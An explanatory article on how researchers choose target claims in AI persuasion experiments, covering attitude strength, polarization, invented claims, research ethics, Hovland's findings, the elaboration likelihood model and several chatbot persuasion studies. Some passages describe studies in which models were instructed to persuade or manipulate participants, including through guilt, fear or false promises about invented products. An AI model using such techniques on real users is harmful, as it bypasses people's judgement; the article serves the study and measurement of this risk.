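# Low-involvement, non-polarized and fictional claims as targets in AI persuasion experiments

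## Why the choice of claim matters in a persuasion experiment

An AI persuasion experiment measures how much a conversation with a language model, or a message written by one, changes what people think. Developers run these experiments to find out what their models can do to users, and academic researchers run them to learn whether machine-written arguments could sway voters, patients or investors. Each experiment has a target claim, which is the statement, policy, product or candidate on which the researchers try to change people's views. Many researchers choose target claims that participants hardly care about, have never come across, or could not have come across because the researchers made them up.

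There are decent reasons, discussed below, to test persuasion on low-involvement, non-polarized or fictional claims, but the results may not carry over to beliefs that matter more to people. A model that persuades people to prefer one imaginary sleep remedy to another may have much less influence on their views of vaccines or of the party they have voted for all their lives.

### Two ratings and a control group

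Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) describes a simple version of the usual procedure. Participants rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rate the claim again. Other researchers replace the written argument with a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had participants in Britain, the United States and India chat with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

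Suppose 200 people rate the statement "The city should fit dimmer street lamps" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A randomly chosen half then talk with a model instructed to argue for dimmer lamps, while the other half, the control group, talk with the model about cooking. Then everyone rates the statement again.

| Group | Average first rating | Average second rating | Change |
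|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about lamps | 46 | 57 | +11 |
| Control | 47 | 50 | +3 |

The shift is the change in the first group minus the change in the control group: (57 − 46) − (50 − 47) = 8 points. Subtracting the control group's change matters because people's answers drift when a researcher asks the same question twice. Some participants think the matter over in between. Others guess what the researcher hopes for, and Anthropic warned that some of its participants may have felt they had to report a change of mind to seem persuadable or to follow the instructions. But a person who remembers their first answer may also stay close to it. Most of Anthropic's participants either kept their first answer or raised it by one point.

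The meaning of the shift depends on what the control group does. Anthropic's control consisted of arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and the average change there was close to zero. This is good evidence that careless clicking doesn't explain the results, but weaker evidence that politeness doesn't, because a participant who wants to look open-minded gains little by conceding that water freezes at some other temperature, but can easily move a point or two on the scale for a policy they have never thought about.

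Akbulut and colleagues set a harder comparison by having their control group turn over information cards slanted towards one side. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In the street-lamp example, a control group that read a slanted leaflet might have gone up by 7 points instead of 3. The measured shift would then fall from 8 points to 4, even though the conversations with the model were the same.

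The researchers also counted people instead of averaging points. Participants who started on the other side of 50 from the model's goal could "flip" by crossing the midpoint, and those who started at 50 or on the model's side could "strengthen" by moving further that way. The researchers compared the odds of each outcome with the odds in the control group. On this count, a person who goes from 48 to 52 has flipped, but a person who goes from 10 to 45 has not, despite moving almost nine times as far. An average doesn't show how the change is distributed, since 8 points could come from everyone moving a little or from one person in ten moving 80 points while the rest don't move.

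The subject of the claim doesn't enter this calculation, so eight points on street lamps look the same in a table as eight points on abortion. But most participants will have formed their view of the lamps about a minute before the model began to argue with them, while many will have held their view of abortion for decades, among friends and relatives who share it. Psychologists describe this difference in terms of attitude strength, the degree to which an attitude (a person's overall evaluation of something) lasts, resists attack and guides thought and behavior. A claim is weakly held if a person's opinion on it has little of this strength, and entrenched if it has a lot.

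### Changing a belief in order to measure the change

When a persuasion experiment works, some participants leave with a belief they did not have before. This hardly matters if the claim is about street lamps. But if the claim is that a vaccine is dangerous, the researchers have given those participants a harmful belief while testing whether a model could persuade them.

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission on research with human subjects issued in 1979, is the usual reference on harm to research participants. Its principle of beneficence requires researchers not to harm the people they study, and to keep possible harms as small as they can against the expected benefits. Akbulut and colleagues cite the report to explain why their own study stops short of serious harm, writing that it is not defensible to induce real harm in experiments on people. Anthropic's researchers likewise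 wrote that studying persuasion "in the wild" might require experimenting with something like an AI-generated disinformation campaign, which they ruled out as unacceptably dangerous.

This is a problem for researchers because regulators most want to know about serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". No ethics board would let researchers cause such harm to measure how often it happens.

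Researchers can use a proxy claim, a low-harm target claim, to learn about influence on claims that would be riskier to test. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, invented the investment funds and food supplements that their model promoted. Researchers usually debrief participants afterwards, telling them what was false or hidden and correcting it. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a video and a written explanation, followed by a mandatory quiz on both.

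Proxy claims do what researchers want only if they spare participants lasting harm and if results on them predict how much the same model would influence belief in entrenched claims. A proxy could meet only one of these conditions. In the extreme case, a claim is so trivial that believing it could hurt nobody, but changes in people's belief in it might then reveal nothing about any belief worth protecting.

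Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm occurs when someone comes to believe or do something against their own interests. Process harm is having one's judgement bypassed through guilt, fear or false promises, and on their account manipulation always involves it, even when it fails. Using an invented supplement limits the outcome harm but not the process harm, since participants may still receive frightening messages about it.

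Researchers also choose weak claims for reasons other than concern for participants. Anthropic said it chose emerging and less polarized issues because opinions on them might be easier to change. That is sensible if the aim is to rank several models, since every model would score zero on a subject where nobody changes their mind. But it means that the researcher has selected claims because they are likely to produce the result being measured. Psychologists noticed this problem long before language models existed.

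### Hovland's puzzle

In the 1930s and 1940s, American social scientists studied propaganda with fascism and the spread of radio in mind. They expected to find a gullible public, but according to Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, people "seemed quite immune to political persuasion". Election surveys suggested that campaigns mostly reinforced voters' existing preferences.

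Experiments gave different results, and many of them came from the psychologist Carl Hovland. According to Shepard's *Carl Iver Hovland*, Hovland led the section of the US War Department that evaluated training programmes and films for the troops during the Second World War. He then founded a research programme on attitude change at Yale, which for more than fifteen years studied what makes a message effective, including who delivers it, whether it gives one side or both, and whether it frightens people. His work is linked to both halves of the puzzle, because Iyengar, Peters and Kinder name the wartime research among the sources of the "minimal effects" view.

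In a Yale laboratory experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students a questionnaire, then articles that they attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources, then a second questionnaire, and a third about a month later. AI persuasion studies now use a similar design, though few include the delayed questionnaire. The Yale topics were controversial at the time, and included whether pharmacies should sell antihistamines without a prescription and whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Most students probably had little social stake in either question.

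In a 1959 article in *American Psychologist*, Hovland addressed the conflict between experimental and survey findings on persuasion. He cited experiments in which a third to a half of the audience, or more, changed their opinions. In the best-known survey of an election campaign, by contrast, researchers estimated that the campaign had changed the political position of only about 5 percent of their respondents. Hovland argued that the two methods were used to study different situations, and that the differences could account for most of the gap.

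One difference between experiments and surveys was the choice of issue. Hovland observed that experimenters normally look for a subject on which a message can change people's attitudes, because a small experiment on any other subject risks finding nothing. Surveys deal with whatever the campaign was about, and people tend to have a long history with that issue and a personal commitment to it. Because experimenters picked issues that people cared little about, they would have found larger effects than surveys did even if their messages were no better.

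Holmes (1969), in *A Plan for the Study of Influence Processes in Military Organizations*, a literature review for the US Army, reports a similar suggestion made by the psychologist Arthur Cohen in 1964. Cohen attributed part of the gap to what Holmes calls "the experimenter's habitual use of attitudes readily susceptible to modification". The Army wanted to know how to control soldiers' attitudes, and Holmes concluded from this that laboratory findings might not be relevant to the behaviour it cared about. Anyone who uses an AI persuasion score to judge a risk to elections faces much the same problem.

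In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* (1960), Muzafer Sherif, who worked with Hovland, complained that studies of attitude change had found movement towards the message, no movement, and movement away from it. Part of his remedy was to stop using one word for different things. He noted that a Baptist says "I am a Baptist" rather than reporting a positive opinion of a particular church. He wanted a term other than "attitude" for the passing opinions people produce to complete a laboratory task. Taken strictly, this would mean that experiments on weakly held and entrenched claims measure different things, and there may be no way to convert results from one to the other. Most later researchers have preferred to treat attitude strength as a matter of degree, which leaves open the possibility of such a conversion.

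Hovland had other explanations besides the issue, and they matter because several of them apply to AI experiments too:

- People in an experiment have to attend to the message. The audience of a real campaign chooses itself, and consists largely of those who already agree.
- Experimenters usually ask for the second opinion straight after the message, while a survey may reach people weeks later.
- Hovland's colleagues mostly tested students in classrooms, where a message could seem to carry the teacher's approval. Surveys sampled the general public.
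- Outside the laboratory people talk to family and friends about what they have heard, and those conversations can undo a change or support it.
- Surveys often rely on people's own accounts of what they have seen or heard, which are unreliable, so a real effect can get lost in bad measurement.

Today's experimenters have dealt with some of these problems. They recruit adults online instead of students, and they know exactly what each participant read. But participants are still a captive audience. They are paid for their attention, they read the message alone, and in most designs they give their second rating within minutes. In their public-policy study, Akbulut and colleagues even barred people from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look up the invented non-profit organisations. Holmes quotes the psychologist Karl Weick's remark about Hovland's article that ordinary life has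 many feedback loops that the laboratory lacks, and that these loops affect influence that has already taken place.

The experiments differed from the surveys in all of these ways at once, so Hovland's comparison could not show how much of the gap came from the issue and how much from the captive audience or the short delay. To find that out, a researcher would have to vary only the claim.

The meaning of "caring little" about an issue also matters. A student in 1950 might have had no view on atomic submarines because the question had never come up. Another might have read about them, formed a view, and not minded giving it up. A third might have cared a lot about keeping their view, even though the people around them didn't argue about submarines. An experimenter looking for opinions that are easy to change could treat the first two as the same kind of case, and could easily mistake the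 third for one of them.

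## Weakly held, non-polarized, unfamiliar and invented claims told apart

Researchers who want a target claim on which beliefs are easy and safe to change usually look for one that is weakly held, non-polarized, unfamiliar or invented. Whether a claim is weakly held or unfamiliar depends on the individual, whether it is polarized depends on how groups view it, and whether it is invented depends on where it came from. People often use these terms interchangeably, perhaps because a single claim can fit all four, as a made-up parking rule for a made-up town does.

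### Definitions and simple measures

A person holds a claim weakly if their opinion on it has little attitude strength. Researchers can't observe how well an opinion will last or resist attack before the experiment starts, so they usually ask about things that tend to go with strength. *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter by Tormala and Rucker (2025), treats certainty and importance as predictors of strength rather than strength itself.

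Researchers can measure how strongly participants hold a view with two questions, each answered from 1 to 7. One is "How certain are you of your view?" The other, as worded in *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of AI-generated podcasts and search results, is "How important is your attitude on this topic to you?" Someone who answers 2 to both probably holds the view weakly, though the cut-off is the researcher's choice. Asking both helps because a person can be quite certain that the city should leave its street lamps alone but not care about the issue.

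The agreement rating is a poor substitute for these questions. Tormala and Rucker point out that an answer at the midpoint can come from indifference or from ambivalence. A person who rates assisted dying at 50 out of 100 may never have thought about it, or may have nursed a dying parent and still feel torn. An extreme rating doesn't guarantee a strongly held view either. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that people strongly endorsed truisms, such as that people should brush their teeth daily, but were easy to argue out of them.

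A claim is polarized if opposed social or political groups hold clearly different views on it. The simplest measure is the gap between group averages, such as the average rating among Democrats minus the average among Republicans. Suppose a sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, and everyone rates three proposals from 0 to 100.

| Proposal | Ratings | Average of everyone | Gap between parties | Average distance from 50 |
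|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer street lamps | In each party, half at 45 and half at 55 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| A new gun law | All Democrats at 90, all Republicans at 10 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Keeping cats indoors | In each party, half at 90 and half at 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Average support is the same for all three, but everyone is near the midpoint on the lamps, while Democrats and Republicans are at opposite ends on the gun law. In a persuasion experiment, an argument for the gun law could raise Democrats' support by 10 points at most, and nearly all of any shift would have to come from Republicans.

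The cat example shows a weakness of the measure. People fall into two camps here as well, but their party doesn't predict which one. If the camps turned out to be bird-watchers and cat owners, comparing those groups would give a gap of 80. A researcher therefore has to decide which groups matter before calculating the gap.

It also matters whether participants know about the partisan gap, because a claim can divide the parties in national surveys while a particular participant doesn't know which party is on which side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, had each participant give their own rating and then guess how Democrats and Republicans would answer. The difference between the two guesses measures perceived polarization.

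A claim is unfamiliar to a person if it concerns something real that they know little or nothing about. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured this by asking participants how much they knew about a topic, with four possible answers: never heard of it, no knowledge, some knowledge, very knowledgeable. When participants then rated their agreement with a statement on the topic, they could also answer "I Don't Know Enough to Say".

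That last option is useful because it separates people with no opinion from people with a weak one. Fisher and colleagues coded it as zero, the midpoint of a scale with three degrees of disagreement and three of agreement. They removed the option after the conversation, so everyone who had chosen it had to move by at least one point. A control group accounts for this when the researchers estimate the model's effect, but for these participants the before-and-after difference reflects forming an opinion rather than changing one.

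Self-reported knowledge correlates only weakly with actual knowledge, so it would be sensible to add a short factual quiz. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which people read either one or six arguments for a department store, then read the same information about a second store. Those who had read only one argument for the first store felt they knew more about the second.

A claim is invented if the experimenter made up its subject, so the experimenter doesn't need a questionnaire to classify it. In a 1999 study by Fabrigar and Petty, which Tormala and Rucker also describe, participants read favourable information about a fictional marine animal called a lemphur and then an unfavourable message about it. Because the animal was fictional, the researchers controlled everything participants knew about it. They could give some people mainly facts and others mainly emotional material,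 then test which kind of unfavourable message worked better on each group.

Invented claims are unfamiliar, since nobody can have prior knowledge of a lemphur, but they aren't necessarily weakly held or non-polarized. Participants may have firm views on wildlife, and a researcher could easily invent a bill and attribute it to one party.

### Cases that separate the four

| Target claim | Weakly held? | Polarized? | Unfamiliar? | Invented? |
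|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezes at 0°C | No | No | No | No |
| The US should keep the penny | By most people | Probably not | No | No |
| All US states should offer covenant marriage | Many have no opinion yet | Once explained | To most people | No |
| A conspiracy theory about an election | By some people | Yes | No | No |
| One fictitious sleep supplement is better than another | At first | No | Yes | Yes |

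The freezing point of water is a non-polarized topic, and belief in it hardly moved in the control condition used by Anthropic. The value of daily toothbrushing is probably just as free of party conflict, but McGuire's participants were easily persuaded to doubt it. A researcher who looked only for the absence of a party gap could choose either claim. McGuire argued that truisms were vulnerable because people had no practice in defending them. This can't be the full explanation, because hardly anyone has had to defend the freezing point of water either. Perhaps it matters that people learn the freezing point as a measured fact, whereas the case for brushing daily rests on expert advice that other expert advice could overturn.

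Americans have handled pennies all their lives, so the question of keeping them in circulation is familiar, but most people could probably change their minds about it without much discomfort. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) puts it in the "low-strength" group of debate topics, based on how far raters' answers lay from neutral.

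Covenant marriage is a form of marriage licence, available in three US states, that requires counselling beforehand and restricts the grounds for divorce. Fisher and colleagues chose it and unilateralism in foreign policy as two obscure topics that conservatives tend to support. Across the two topics, 53 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats reported no prior knowledge. Most participants treated the chatbot as a search engine, and about four in five opened by asking what the topic was. After talking to a version of the model instructed to be neutral, Republicans on average moved towards support and Democrats towards opposition.

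Measuring the party gap beforehand would have missed this, because people can't disagree about something they haven't heard of. The claim was unfamiliar, but it touched on views about marriage and divorce that participants already had. But on the two topics that the researchers expected liberals to favour, the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife trafficking) and zoning for multifamily housing, both parties moved towards support. The researchers suggest that without party leaders to guide them, people respond to whichever side of an issue they notice. For example, a conservative may like the Lacey Act for its criminal penalties.

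Nobody can safely guess from the subject alone whether an obscure issue will divide people. It would be better to give a separate group a neutral explanation and measure the gap between the parties. That group would have to be fairly large. Fisher and colleagues had 299 participants spread over two parties, three versions of the model and two topics of each kind, so each topic's neutral result came from only about 25 people per party.

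Nearly everyone has heard the conspiracy theory about a stolen election, and the parties are far apart on it, but a particular voter may hold only a weak view, rating the theory at 50 and their certainty at 1. The theory may be made up, but it isn't "invented" in the sense used here because the experimenter didn't make it up. Researchers can also vary polarization and personal importance separately. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Mullinix did this in a 2016 experiment on tax cuts and an education bill. He varied how divided the parties appeared to be and whether the proposal would directly affect the participant, and both influenced people's support.

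In their health experiment, Akbulut and colleagues kept participants engaged by letting them choose whether to read about invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. Those who chose sleep compared a fast-acting product that could leave them groggy in the morning with a slower, less risky one. Someone who lies awake most nights has no prior loyalty to either product but has good reason to care which is better. Psychologists call this personal relevance "issue involvement", and it can be high from the start even though the opinion is new.

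### Choosing by topic and choosing by person

Most researchers select claims by topic: they decide that opinions on an issue are weak or non-polarized on average, then give it to whoever takes part. Anthropic's researchers relied on their own judgement to choose issues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether warning people about a chatbot's persuasive aims protects them, used earlier results instead. It took 60 British policy positions on which a previous experiment had found high levels of persuasion, so that the warning would have some persuasion to reduce. A disclosure that included the chatbot's instructions reduced the shift in opinion by about 6 points on the less persuadable half of the issues and by nearly 8 on the other half. But even the less persuadable half had been chosen for being persuadable, so the comparison can't establish how well the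 warning would work on issues where opinions barely move.

Selecting by topic lets researchers choose claims in advance and keep dangerous ones out of the study altogether, but an average may describe few of the people it covers. Salvi and colleagues' low-strength group contains the penny, but also abortion and the death penalty, while school uniforms are in the high-strength group. Each topic had only twenty raters, so chance may have strongly affected the grouping. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), says that strength intuitively reflects how controversial or polarized a topic is and how easily opinions on it can be swayed. These are different properties, and distance from neutral doesn't directly measure any of them. A proposition that every rater strongly agreed with would get the highest possible score without being controversial.

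The researchers also calculated each participant's own distance from neutral before the debate. This distance correlated "very poorly" with the topic groups, and it predicted far better than they did whether someone would change their answer. This is good evidence for choosing by person, that is, asking each participant about certainty, importance or knowledge and sorting the answers afterwards. Salvi and colleagues asked one such question, about how much participants had previously thought about the topic.

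Some researchers look for settled views in what people write. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalized stories about policy risks, a language model read participants' open-ended answers and marked those that mentioned prior familiarity or said that the task had confirmed an existing belief. A remark such as "I have chronic pain" didn't count, because people can have experience of an issue without having made up their minds about it. With this method, people who write little will appear to have no settled view. The task may also have influenced the answers, since participants wrote them afterward. Ratings collected beforehand avoid that influence, but they make people think about how certain they are just before someone tries to persuade them.

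Choosing by person also makes it harder to tell whether people move further because their opinions are weak. People who are unsure about abortion may differ from people who are certain in many other ways, such as following politics less or being more willing to agree with whoever spoke last. One remedy is to have every participant rate several issues and then randomly assign each of them either an issue on which they are certain or one on which they are not. This makes the two groups comparable, but the topics now differ, because the uncertain issues will more often be ones like street lamps. To separate the effect of the topic from that of the person, a researcher would need both kinds of rating, and enough people who are certain about street lamps or unsure about abortion.

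A participant's low certainty about a claim also doesn't make the claim safe to test. Someone who is unsure whether a vaccine is dangerous would pass a screening for weakly held opinions, but a persuasive model could talk that person out of getting vaccinated. Researchers who screen participants by certainty therefore still have to screen the topics for harm.

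## Issue involvement and the elaboration likelihood model

The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) is the best-known theory of how issue involvement (the personal relevance of a claim) affects persuasion. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it from the late 1970s, when their field had many persuasion experiments but little agreement about what they meant. For example, crediting a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made it less persuasive in a few.

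If the ELM is right, people who don't care about a claim change their minds for different reasons from people who do. A chatbot's success in persuading participants about a low-stakes topic, such as dimmer street lamps, might then depend mostly on how authoritative it sounds, while its success on a claim that affects their lives would depend on how well it argues.

### How the ELM works

Elaboration means careful thought about the merits of the arguments in a message. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, treat it as a continuum that runs from ignoring the arguments to examining every one. On their account, a message in favour of dimmer street lamps would affect a reader roughly as follows:

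1. The reader has some degree of motivation to think about the message. A person who lives on the street has more than a visitor does. Some people also enjoy thinking for its own sake, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition.
2. The reader needs the ability to think about it too. Distraction, a confusing text or ignorance of the subject can defeat even a motivated reader.
3. With enough of both, the reader weighs the arguments. Mostly favourable thoughts move them towards dimmer lamps, and mostly unfavourable thoughts move them away. This is the "central route".
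4. Without motivation or ability, or if their thoughts don't settle the matter, the reader may fall back on a cue, which is any feature that makes agreement seem reasonable without a look at the arguments. An expert author, an attractive speaker or a long list of points can all serve. This is the "peripheral route". If there is no cue, the reader keeps the view they had.
5. A change that comes through the central route should last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and do more to guide behaviour.

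Most people fall somewhere between the two routes, and cues influence them more as they scrutinize the arguments less. The same feature can work in different ways. An expert's name might persuade a reader who is skimming but prompt another to study the arguments. Careful thought can also be biased, since a reader can spend all their effort looking for faults in a conclusion they dislike.

Involvement should therefore make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less persuasive, as long as people think about them fairly. It doesn't make people easier or harder to persuade in general.

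### The exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. They told the students that the university was reviewing its policies and wanted some recorded policy statements rated for broadcast quality. Each student heard one recording, which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

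- **Start date.** Half of the students read that the changes under review would take effect the following year. The other half read that they would take effect in ten years, long after they had left.
- **Arguments.** Some recordings gave eight strong arguments, such as evidence that exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. Others gave eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job.
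- **Source.** The recording was supposedly based on a report either by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or by a class at a local high school. The voice was the same.

Keeping the number of arguments at eight was important because a listener can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them. An earlier experiment by Shelly Chaiken had instead compared messages with two and six arguments.

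The table shows each group's average attitude to the exam, in standard deviations from the whole sample's average. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| Recording | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

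Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 on average, while the expert source added about 0.1. Among students who would not have to sit it, the advantage of strong arguments fell to about 0.3 and that of the expert source rose to 0.7.

Averaged over all four recordings, though, the two groups agreed with the message almost equally, at 0.07 and −0.03, so involvement mainly changed what the students responded to. It didn't affect how many arguments they could remember either, so the uninvolved students had apparently taken in the message but given less weight to its quality. The attention checks that online researchers use would not have detected this difference.

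Each group had only about 18 students. Only the two groups who heard strong arguments for an exam next year differed reliably from the students who heard nothing. The uninvolved students who heard an expert give strong arguments were more than half a standard deviation above that baseline, but with groups this small the difference could have been chance. So the experiment does not support the common assumption that people are easy to persuade when they have little at stake.

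Petty and colleagues counted arguments as strong if they had mostly produced favourable thoughts in a pretest, and as weak if they had mostly produced counterarguments. This is reasonable for testing the effect of involvement, but it doesn't explain what makes an argument strong, so a developer couldn't use the ELM to work out in advance whether a chatbot's argument is a good one.

The most important feature of the design for choosing target claims is that all of the students heard about the same exam at their own university. They also knew equally little about it beforehand, so the researchers could attribute the difference to personal relevance. But because the topic never changed, the experiment doesn't show how persuasion works on low-involvement topics. Replacing abortion with street lamps changes the personal stakes, but it also changes how much people know and what arguments are available.

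Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with advertisements for a disposable razor, where the cue was whether sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed it. Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, tested the idea outside the laboratory, on adults of various ages and educational backgrounds, with a message about the risks of burning coal for electricity. Credible sources were more persuasive than less credible ones only among people who were unlikely to think hard about the message.

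### Values, outcomes and impressions

Earlier psychologists had mostly found that involved people were harder to persuade, whatever the arguments. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, tried to explain the conflict by combining the results of 38 studies. They concluded that researchers had been using one word for three different states:

- Value-relevant involvement arises when a claim touches the values by which people define themselves, as abortion does for many.
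- Outcome-relevant involvement arises when a claim affects whether people will get something they want fairly soon, such as a degree.
- Impression-relevant involvement arises when people expect others to judge them by the opinion they give.

Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues did most of the research on value-relevant involvement. They thought of an attitude as a range of positions, some of which a person finds acceptable, some objectionable and some neither. Highly involved people find most positions objectionable, so a message on the subject usually argues for one they have already rejected.

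The next table shows the difference in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative number means that involvement reduced persuasion.

| Kind of involvement | Studies | Overall | With strong arguments | With weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

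The outcome-relevant studies fit the ELM, since involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. In the value-relevant studies, involvement reduced persuasion even when the arguments were strong, though less than when they were weak. This evidence suggests that the involvement of a committed opponent of abortion differs in kind, not only in degree, from that of a student with an upcoming exam.

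The studies also differed in their topics. Thirteen of the 15 value-relevant studies used social policy issues, and in most of them participants already knew a fair amount about the issue. Sixteen of the 20 outcome-relevant studies used college issues, and 11 of those used the comprehensive exam. Johnson and Eagly acknowledged that they couldn't tell how much of the difference in results came from the kind of involvement and how much from knowledge or subject matter.

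Three of the value-relevant studies varied involvement by giving people different topics, as AI researchers do when they compare a polarized issue with a trivial one. Two of the three had unusually large effects, and when Johnson and Eagly removed them and one other outlier, the effect of value-relevant involvement shrank from −0.48 to −0.32. They warned that comparisons between topics are especially likely to confound involvement with knowledge. A difference in persuasion between street lamps and abortion in an AI experiment therefore probably overstates the effect of involvement alone.

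Petty and Cacioppo objected to the three-way division in a 1990 comment in *Psychological Bulletin*. They thought personal relevance alone was enough. Relevance makes people think more, and whether they think fairly depends on factors such as how much they know and how firm their view already is. The involved participants in the value-relevant studies tended to have firm views and counterarguments ready, which could explain their resistance without a separate kind of involvement.

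Johnson and Eagly defended the division in a reply. They had already argued in their original article that the value-relevant studies varied involvement in so many ways that a critic would need a different confound to explain each one. This only partly answers the objection, because ten of the 15 studies sorted participants by their own answers about the issue, and in most samples people who call an issue important are likely to know more about it. The two sides were closer on what to predict in practice. As Johnson and Eagly noted, Petty and Cacioppo had accepted in 1986 that their usual predictions might fail when an issue was tied to central values.

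Researchers can measure the three kinds of involvement separately without settling this dispute. In *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, Cho and Boster (2005) wrote questions for each kind and asked 283 students to answer them about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste. The answers separated into the three expected groups. Outcome-relevant involvement was most closely associated with seeking information, while both value- and outcome-relevant involvement were associated with extreme attitudes. A single question about importance can't make these distinctions, since a person might answer 7 about a pension rule because it affects their income and 7 about abortion because of their faith.

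In his doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, Johnson ran two experiments that varied outcome-relevant involvement. Involvement increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, as the ELM implies, but only among people who knew little about the topic. Johnson used self-reported knowledge in one experiment and manipulated knowledge in the other. He concluded that outcome-relevant involvement may not affect firmly established attitudes.

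This fits a suggestion in the earlier review that the effect might occur only when people are forming an attitude, not changing one. If so, the classic evidence for the ELM would apply best to unfamiliar and invented claims, and least well to the entrenched claims they are supposed to stand in for.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

In 1989, Johnson and Eagly found signs that the results depended on who ran the experiment. They split the studies of outcome-relevant involvement into those by researchers with links to Ohio State University, including Petty and Cacioppo, and the rest. In the Ohio State studies, involvement raised persuasion by 0.56 with strong arguments and lowered it by 0.58 with weak ones. In the other studies, the figures were 0.14 and 0.01, and neither differed reliably from zero. The strong arguments seemed equally strong in both sets, and the weak ones equally weak.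 Johnson and Eagly wondered whether the Ohio State group had made its participants feel more involved or had left weaker results unpublished, but they couldn't check.

Many Labs 3, a project that reran well-known psychology experiments at many universities, tested the related prediction that argument quality matters more to people who are high in need for cognition. It repeated a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition did not reliably change the size of this difference.

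Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had limitations, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. They found the predicted effect with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The revised procedure again produced the effect, but it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had reported. This time it was not reliably larger than the effect with the Many Labs 3 procedure.

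So the effect of need for cognition is probably real but small. A study would need roughly 300 participants, about twice as many as heard the exam recordings, to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size Ebersole and colleagues found. But none of these replications varied personal relevance, so they are only indirect evidence about the exam experiment.

Some psychologists accept the findings but doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that an expert's endorsement and a statistic are both evidence for a conclusion, and that people use them in the same way. Experimenters had usually described the source in a line or two and then presented pages of argument. Uninvolved people may have relied on the source only because it took less effort to use.

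### A test with a chatbot

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to test whether elaboration and tailoring make a message more persuasive. They ran two online experiments in the United States in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 people on how far schools should keep teachers' social and political views out of the classroom. They chose both issues because they were divisive. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position in one of four ways:

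- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's age, religion, occupation, party and other details;
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4, with the same details, argued its case directly;
- a "motivational interview", also of six turns, in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change and offered no new arguments.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The researchers expected the single generic message to have the smallest effect and the interview the largest, with the others between them in the order given here.

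The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation did about equally well. The shifts were around 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points between methods. The interview was generally the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. People also became more willing, by a similar amount, to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for, but they didn't consistently come to see their opponents as more reasonable.

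Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision. Their results clearly count against the assumption that a conversation persuades better because it makes people think. But they are weaker evidence against the ELM, because the researchers varied how much people interacted with GPT-4. A person can type six short replies without considering an argument, and someone who has cared about immigration for years might think hard about a single message.

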